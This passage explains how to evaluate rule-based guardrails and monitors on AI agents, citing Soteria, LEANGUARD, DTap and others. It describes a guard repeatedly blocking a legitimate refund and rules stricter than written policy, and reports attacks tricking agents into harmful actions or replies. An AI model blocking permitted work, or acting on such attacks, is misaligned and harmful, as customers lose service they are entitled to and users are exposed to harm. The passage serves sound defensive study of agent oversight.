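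The agent may still depart from a correct plan. In Soteria's strict mode, the agent can call only the tools that the plan allows at the current stage. The table traces a request to cancel reservation RES123.

| Stage | Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | `Get-Resv("RES123")` | The tool returns the booking |
| Check for flown flights | `Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other")` | Soteria refuses and lists the calls available at this stage |
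| Check for flown flights | `No-Flown("RES123")` | True, so the passenger has not flown |
| Check the booking's age | `Hours-Diff()` | 12 hours |
| Apply the 24-hour rule | None | The booking qualifies |
| Cancel | `Cancel-Resv("RES123", "other")` | The tool cancels the reservation |
| Finished | Any further call | Soteria ignores it |

Like MENTOR's refusals with advice, this refusal includes what the agent can do next. Strict mode also prompts the agent to continue if it stops before the end of the plan. However, strict mode can block harmless requests. For example, if the customer also asked to see another reservation, the agent could not look it up at the cancellation stage.

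For their main tests, He, Desai and colleagues used a more flexible mode. The agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may call other tools, and a separate monitor blocks any call that breaks a rule. They tested four models on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a test of long jobs such as editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, whether or not it broke a rule.

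| Model | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no guardrail | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, no guardrail | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 60.0 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 | 62.0 | 37.7 | 45.6 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 | 70.0 | 38.6 | 56.1 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 | 88.0 | 53.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 | 18.6 |

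Soteria helped every model with the airline and retail tasks, with a very large improvement for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail. On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. He, Desai and colleagues still report better success there because they count a task as successful only if the agent broke no rules. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 11.6 to 18.6 per cent.

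No run with Soteria broke a rule, but the test checks the same rules that the system enforces, as with Agent-C. The team also corrected and added rules while checking the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than new tasks.

He, Desai and colleagues compared Soteria with three systems that check calls but have no verified plan. In retail, these systems lowered task completion in 9 of 12 comparisons with the unguarded models. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, completed 53.5 per cent of tasks unguarded, but between 35.1 and 44.7 per cent with these systems. As with Agent-C, a refusal may have left the agent with no other way to finish the task.

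Soteria costs more in conversations because it makes a new plan each time the user replies. The average airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents instead of 3.1, and the average retail task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost 64 cents instead of 37. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the cost per task fell from 97 to 43 cents. He, Desai and colleagues attribute the saving to the plan preventing wasted steps, but the cost would also fall if the agent gave up sooner.

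Soteria's parts were also added one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54 per cent of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 58 per cent, each 6 points more than without a plan. When the plans were verified and built from tested parts, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times and Gemini 3 Flash 22 times, because neither had to follow its plan. Adding the monitor stopped all of these violations, and GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate rose from 54 to 60 per cent while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 62.

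## Testing whether a rule helped and finding what it broke

A rule that blocks forbidden actions can still make a system worse if it also blocks correct ones or leaves the policy with no way to finish the task. To measure the rule's effect, a developer needs to know what action the policy proposed, whether it was wrong, and how the conversation went afterwards. Tests that don't affect users are a sensible place to start.

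### Log both actions and run the rule silently

The log should record the action the policy proposed separately from the action the system executed. Suppose a rule changes the television seller's `agree` to `counter(230)`. Recording only the executed action would make the policy look better than it is, while recording only the proposed action would make it look as if the seller had accepted $225. The log should also include the rule's name and version, and the facts the rule used at that moment, since an order or account may change before anyone reads the log.

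A developer can check that the log is complete by replaying it through the rules. In *LEANGUARD*, a replay reproduced all 7,720 of the system's live decisions. If a replay gives a different decision, the log probably lacks something the rule depended on.

The next step is to run the rule silently. Code evaluates the rule on every turn and records the result, but the system still takes the policy's action. If even one failure would be serious, as with the login rule, the silent run should use old conversations or a test system.

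*LEANGUARD* replayed 1,390 conversations in which agents had worked without rules. The agents had made 312 invalid calls and 187 that skipped a required earlier step, along with other breaches. Only 33 of these calls had gone through and changed anything, so counting how often the rules fired would have greatly exaggerated the harm they could prevent. The true number is probably higher, because the replay could not check whether customers had confirmed the changes.

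### Have people judge both kinds of turn

Reviewers should judge one sample of turns where the rule would fire and another where it would not. For example, if the rule would have fired on 400 of the 10,000 turns in a silent run, they would sample from those 400 and from the other 9,600.

| | Turns | Turns judged | Policy's action wrong | Estimated errors in all such turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule would fire | 400 | 100 | 80 | 320 |
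| Rule would not fire | 9,600 | 200 | 4 | 192 |

The rule would catch about 320 errors, miss 192 and override 80 correct actions. The number of missed errors is very uncertain because the estimate rests on 4 errors in 200 turns, and the true number could be from about 50 to 480.

For each error that the rule catches, reviewers should also judge whether the rule's correction is right. They should see the policy's action and the rule's action in random order, without knowing which is which, and they need the facts that the rule had. In *LEANGUARD*, a language model judged the conversations and flagged 88 in which the system had allowed every call. Some of its objections ignored facts that the system had checked. For example, it objected in 18 cases where the agent had switched on roaming because the customer's phone was abroad. Other objections pointed to requirements that had no rule, such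 as not transferring a customer to a person too early. A developer would find such gaps only by reviewing turns on which no rule fired.

### Compare paired conversations

A silent run cannot show what happens after a correction. For that, the developer has to run the same conversations with and without the rule, and change nothing else. (The bargaining experiments changed the policy along with the rules, so they could not separate the two effects.)

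Eberhart and McMillan (2021), in *Dialogue Management for Interactive API Search*, tested dialogue policies for a system that helps programmers find functions in a software library. They ran each policy with the same 1,000 simulated users, keeping the target functions, opening queries and random seeds the same. Two policies' conversations with the same user were therefore identical until the policies chose different actions.

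Comparing pairs of conversations on the same task is less informative when the agent chooses its words at random. One model in *LEANGUARD* solved 43 tasks only when the system refused calls without explanation, and 30 only when it explained the refusals. In 51 of those 73 tasks, neither conversation contained a refusal, so explanations can't account for the difference. The other 22 split 13 to 9, which could easily be chance.

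Running the agent twice without the rule shows how often paired conversations differ by chance. In a simulation, the developer can also save the conversation when the rule first fires, then continue it several times with the correction and several times without. With real users, the developer can randomly assign conversations to a version with or without the rule, as long as the rule is not essential for safety.

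It is also useful to compare the rule with a placebo that interrupts the agent equally often but at random. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model that predicted when an agent was about to fail. When it predicted a failure, a program undid the agent's last action and let it try again. One agent answered 57 per cent of a set of questions correctly on its own, 51 per cent with these interventions, and 49 per cent when the program intervened equally often at random. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. A hand-written gate that sends calls back interrupts an agent in much the same way as this predictor did.

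### Report more than the outcome the rule targets

The table shows several outcomes from *LEANGUARD*, which tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks each.

| Outcome | No rules | Refusal only | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline tasks completed | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom tasks completed | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
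| Conversations in which a forbidden call took effect | At least 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Conversations that the judging model flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The fourth row shows the outcome the rules target, which is zero by design, as it was for Agent-C and Soteria. Over all tasks, completion fell from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent with explanations, which could be due to chance, but in retail it fell by 7.9 points. One possible cause is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. This rule is stricter than the shop's written policy and contributed to 158 refusals. The researchers did not test the system without it.

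The same system shows a much larger trade-off on DTap, a test in which attackers try to trick agents into doing harm. The researchers let the agents read data but not change it. This cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changes, attack success fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent without reducing success on ordinary tasks. Measuring only attack success would make the rules seem to work equally well everywhere.

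Some attacks need no tool call because the harm is in the text of the reply. The rules checked only tool calls, and these attacks still succeeded 30.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.0 per cent without rules.

A report on a dialogue rule should also include the number of turns, the number of conversations passed to a person, and the cost. A rule can improve one measure of accuracy while worsening another. For example, the mask in Hybrid Code Networks lowered the share of correct turns but slightly raised the share of entirely correct dialogues.

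### When a rule pays for its mistakes

Let e be the policy's error rate, r the share of its errors that the rule catches, s the chance that the rule's correction is right, and w the share of right actions that the rule spoils. The rule then changes accuracy by

e·r·s − (1 − e)·w

The first term is the gain from corrected errors and the second is the loss from wrongful overrides. The table uses r = 0.6, s = 0.9 and w = 0.02.

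| Policy's error rate | Errors corrected | Right actions spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.2 points | 1.4 points | +14.8 points |
| 10% | 5.4 points | 1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| 3.6% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | 0 |
| 2% | 1.1 points | 2.0 points | −0.9 points |

The rule is the same in every row, but it helps a poor policy and harms a good one. This may partly explain why AnyTOD's recommendations helped in new domains but not on familiar tasks.

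In the reviewers' example, if 90 per cent of the rule's corrections are right, the rule fixes 288 of the 320 errors it catches and spoils 80 right actions. That is a gain of 208 in 10,000 turns, or 2.1 points. The 192 errors it misses do not affect this gain, so a developer who only wants to know whether the rule helps can review only the turns on which it fires. The rule helps if the policy's action was wrong on more than 1/(1 + s) of those turns, where s is the share of corrections that are right. When s is 0.9, this threshold is about 53 per cent.

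Vasudev and colleagues give the same condition for whole tasks. Their recovery rate, the share of failures that an intervention turns into successes, corresponds to r × s. Their disruption rate corresponds to w. An intervention helps when the agent's failure rate without it is above

w / (r·s + w)

*GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed to apply this formula. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 of 580 tasks and failed 151. After checks on its tool calls were added, it completed 30 of the tasks it had failed and failed 2 that it had completed. The table compares these results with those of a 50-task pilot by Vasudev and colleagues, in which an agent did chores in a simulated household.

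| | Failure rate without help | Failures recovered | Successes spoiled | Break-even failure rate | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | 26% | 19.9% | 0.5% | 2.3% | +4.8 points |
| Vasudev and colleagues, pilot | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% | +4.7 points |

The gains are almost equal, but the household interventions helped only because the agent nearly always failed without them. Another agent answered a set of questions correctly 64 per cent of the time on its own, and similar interventions lowered its success by about 26 percentage points. Yet the predictor of failures was accurate on question-answering tasks that it had not seen in training, scoring 0.94 at telling failures from successes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

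Both estimates in the table depend on small numbers. With only 2 spoiled tasks, the break-even rate for the checks on tool calls could be as high as about 8 per cent. Those checks also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that generated the tasks and scored the results, so the checks and the scoring may share mistakes. The household pilot succeeded in 16 of 150 runs (10.7 per cent), so its disruption rate is very uncertain. If the true disruption rate were 80 per cent, the break-even point would rise to 87 per cent, just below the agent's actual failure rate. On the full set of 202 household tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

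### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a corrected error would have done harm H and a spoiled action does harm K, the rule is worth having when

e·r·s·H > (1 − e)·w·K

At an error rate of 2 per cent, the rule in the earlier table lowers accuracy, but it is still worthwhile if H is more than about 1.8 times K. For the bank's login rule, H is far larger than K, so the rule can be worthwhile even if most of its interventions are unnecessary. For a rule about repeated questions, the two harms are similar, so accuracy is a better guide.

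The formula also ignores later turns. Vasudev and colleagues found that undoing an agent's first action often made it abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions until the program reached its limit. In a negotiation, one unwanted counteroffer might end a conversation that would otherwise have led to a sale. These effects show up in paired conversations but not in separate judgements of each turn.

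### Why old logs mislead

Suppose that in an old log, the television seller accepts $225, and the buyer thanks the seller and pays. A rule with a $230 minimum would have changed `agree` to `counter(230)`. Nobody knows whether this buyer would have paid the extra $5 or left, and the rest of the log no longer applies because the buyer was answering a different message. For the same reason, a silent run is most reliable up to the first time the rule fires in each conversation.

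A recent experiment in *LEANGUARD* has the same limitation. A program reviewed 252 calls that the rules had refused because of a wrong detail, such as the payment method for a refund. For 88 of them, it found an altered call and proved that the rules allowed it. The agents never received these corrections, but in 22 of the 88 cases the agent had later made the altered call itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This is encouraging, but agents that can correct their own calls may also be better at the rest of the task. The proof also shows only that the rules permit the altered call, not that the customer wants, for example, the refund on the original card.

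Williams and colleagues compared a learned policy with the hand-written rules of Microsoft's customer-support system, but all their logs came from the rules. They replaced the first wrong action in each dialogue with the right one and discarded everything after it, because they did not know how the customer would have replied.

The shortened dialogues created a new difficulty. Each one ended at the rules' first mistake, so the learned policy never had to deal with the turns that would have followed. Counting entirely correct dialogues would have favoured it. Williams and colleagues instead compared how long each system went before its first wrong action:

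ΔP = (dialogues in which the learned policy lasted longer − dialogues in which the rules lasted longer) / all test dialogues

For example, if the learned policy lasts longer in 40 of 148 dialogues, the rules last longer in 25, and the rest are ties, then ΔP is (40 − 25)/148, or about 0.10. The earlier result that the learned policy overtook the production rules after about 30 training dialogues is based on ΔP.

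This measure still limits how well the learned policy can score, because the policy can lose in any dialogue but can win only where the rules made a mistake. The rules got 64.9 per cent of the forgotten-password dialogues entirely right, so even a perfect policy could not achieve a ΔP above 0.351 there. For blocked accounts the limit was 0.579. A positive score is therefore good evidence that the learned policy made its first mistake later than the rules did, but it does not show which system recovered better from mistakes or solved more of the customers' problems. The dialogues were also short, averaging 2.2 system turns.

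### Disagreement is not error

Counting how often a learned policy and hand-written rules disagree can be a misleading way to compare them, as the API-search study shows. An API is a set of functions that programmers can use in their own software. Eberhart and McMillan wrote one policy by hand and trained another by reinforcement learning. At each turn, the system could ask for a better query, suggest keywords, list results or recommend one function, with or without its full documentation. The reward subtracted 1 point for each turn, and more for unrequested lists or long documentation.

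The two policies chose differently at least once in 80.1 per cent of simulated conversations about libssh, a library for network connections, and in 92.3 per cent of those about Allegro, a library for video games. Their average rewards were similar, with no statistically significant differences.

For libssh, Eberhart and McMillan also recorded what the hand-written policy would have done at every turn of the learned policy's conversations. The two policies agreed on 3,591 of 5,099 actions, or 70 per cent. Enforcing the hand-written choice would therefore have changed about 30 per cent of the actions, with no evidence that the conversations would improve. The hand-written policy would have suggested keywords 201 times, compared with 27 times for the learned policy.

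In one conversation, the best search result had a similarity score of only 0.206. The hand-written policy would have shown a summary of that function, but the learned policy showed the full documentation, and it was the function the user wanted. In another conversation, the best result scored 0.597 and the learned policy showed only the summary. That function was the wrong one, so the shorter reply avoided a penalty.

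Similar averages do not prove that the policies are equally good for every user. All these users were simulated, and Eberhart and McMillan reported the best-performing versions of the learned policy, which may overstate how well it usually performs. They later tested the learned policy with four programmers, but compared it with a plain search engine rather than with the hand-written policy. Disagreements between the policies are still useful for choosing which turns to review, as long as reviewers then decide which action was better.

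### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong state | The rule's facts differ from the source database, or one missing fact causes many refusals | Look up facts at the time of the check, and log a failed lookup separately from a negative answer |
| Misread request | The user repeats or rewords a request after the rule fires | Show the user how the system understood the request, and ask when it is unsure |
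| Conflicting rules | Two rules demand different actions, or no permitted action remains | Set priorities, and test the rules together on old conversations |
| Repeated refusals | The agent proposes the same blocked call again | Explain which condition failed and how to meet it, limit retries, then involve a person |
| Situation the policy never met in training | The policy makes more errors in the turns after an override | Train the policy with the rule switched on, or fire the rule less often |
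| Outdated rule | More of the rule's firings hit right actions, or staff often reverse its decisions | Keep a review date, and run the rule silently again after each change to the policy |
| Unmarked overrides in training data | A retrained policy copies the rule where the rule should not apply | Record whether the policy, a rule or a person chose each action |

A single wrong fact can make a whole conversation fail. In the medical part of DTap, *LEANGUARD*'s system refused to register patients, and later calls failed because there was no patient on record. This accounted for 992 of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed without the rules but failed with them. The developer should look for the first refusal, because it causes most of the others.

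Misread requests can also make a rule too permissive. *LEANGUARD* used a separate language model to record whether customers had confirmed a change. Some of these records were wrong. For example, some showed an approval but left out the customer's limit on the payment. The rule then allowed the call, so there was no refusal for a developer to investigate. A developer could find the problem only by sampling turns on which the rule did not fire. Misread requests mostly had the opposite effect on the purchasing agent studied by Zhang and colleagues, which skipped permitted work.

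Rules can also conflict with the task. In DTap, any sensitive change required an approval, but the researchers deliberately issued none, which accounts for another 810 of the lost tasks. An operator might create the same conflict by accident, for example by requiring a manager's approval for refunds in a system that has no way to request it.

A guard that refuses a call without giving a reason often ends up refusing it again. In *LEANGUARD*, agents repeated a refused call unchanged 30 per cent of the time when they got no explanation and 22 per cent when they got one. Explanations also raised the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent, so most still did not recover. In a case from *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard blocked a legitimate refund three times because it did not accept the customer's pre-approval as proof of a completed review. The assistant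 already had the right evidence, so trying again could not help, and it passed the customer to a human agent. Naik and colleagues allow two retries, then block the call and alert a person, who receives the full conversation history.

Unfamiliar situations may explain some of the harm that Vasudev and colleagues observed. Nearly all of it came from interventions at an agent's first or second step, when the agent would have succeeded immediately on its own. They recommend waiting until the third step to intervene. That is reasonable for advice about likely failures, but a login rule has to apply from the start. Instead of delaying the rule, a developer can add conversations with login refusals to the policy's training.

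A rule can become outdated even if the company's policy and the law stay the same. If retraining lowers the learned policy's error rate from 30 to 2 per cent, the rule in the break-even table goes from adding 14.8 points to subtracting 0.9.

Unmarked overrides are especially harmful in reinforcement learning. Suppose the seller's policy proposes `agree` at $225, a rule changes it to `counter(230)`, and the buyer pays $230. If the training program receives only the proposal and the sale, it credits the sale to `agree` and makes that action more likely. In supervised training, if the log contains only executed actions, the new policy learns to copy the rule, including its mistaken overrides, and may repeat them after the developer has corrected the rule.

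### When to turn corrections into training data

A correction is a good training example if a person has confirmed it and the policy's input includes the information needed to tell when it applies. For example, if the input doesn't show whether a customer has logged in, the policy might learn from the login rule's corrections to ask every customer to log in, even those who already have.

As in the customer-support study, the developer should keep the conversation up to the correction, add the right action, and remove the later turns, because they respond to the original mistake. To get examples of what follows the right action, the developer has to collect new conversations in which the system takes it.

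Conversation Learner, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2020, supports this way of working. The tool converts a developer's flow chart into a trainable model. The developer then corrects mistakes in logged conversations, and the corrections become training data. The customer-support study also took examples from a flow chart. Williams and colleagues generated 325 dialogues from the rules for blocked accounts and added them to the 56 real ones available for training. This greatly improved the learned policy, probably because the generated dialogues covered parts of a large flow chart that the real ones missed. Such examples also pass on any mistakes in the rules, so someone should check them first.

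Developers can also add corrections during reinforcement learning. In the name-dialling simulation, Williams and colleagues added one labelled dialogue before the first conversation and another after every hundred, up to ten. After each reward update, the program checked whether the network still reproduced all the labelled dialogues. If not, it retrained the network on them until it did. This prevents the reward updates from undoing a correction, but it requires the corrections to be consistent, because a network cannot reproduce two different answers to exactly the same situation.

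Some corrections are better left as rules. A temporary discount may end before the next training run, and a legally required notice needs exact wording. Training is more useful for errors that recur in many forms, such as asking for a date the user has already given but phrased differently. After retraining, the developer can run the old rule silently again and remove it if the policy no longer repeats the question. The login rule should stay, because passing a test doesn't guarantee that the policy will never read out account details to a stranger.
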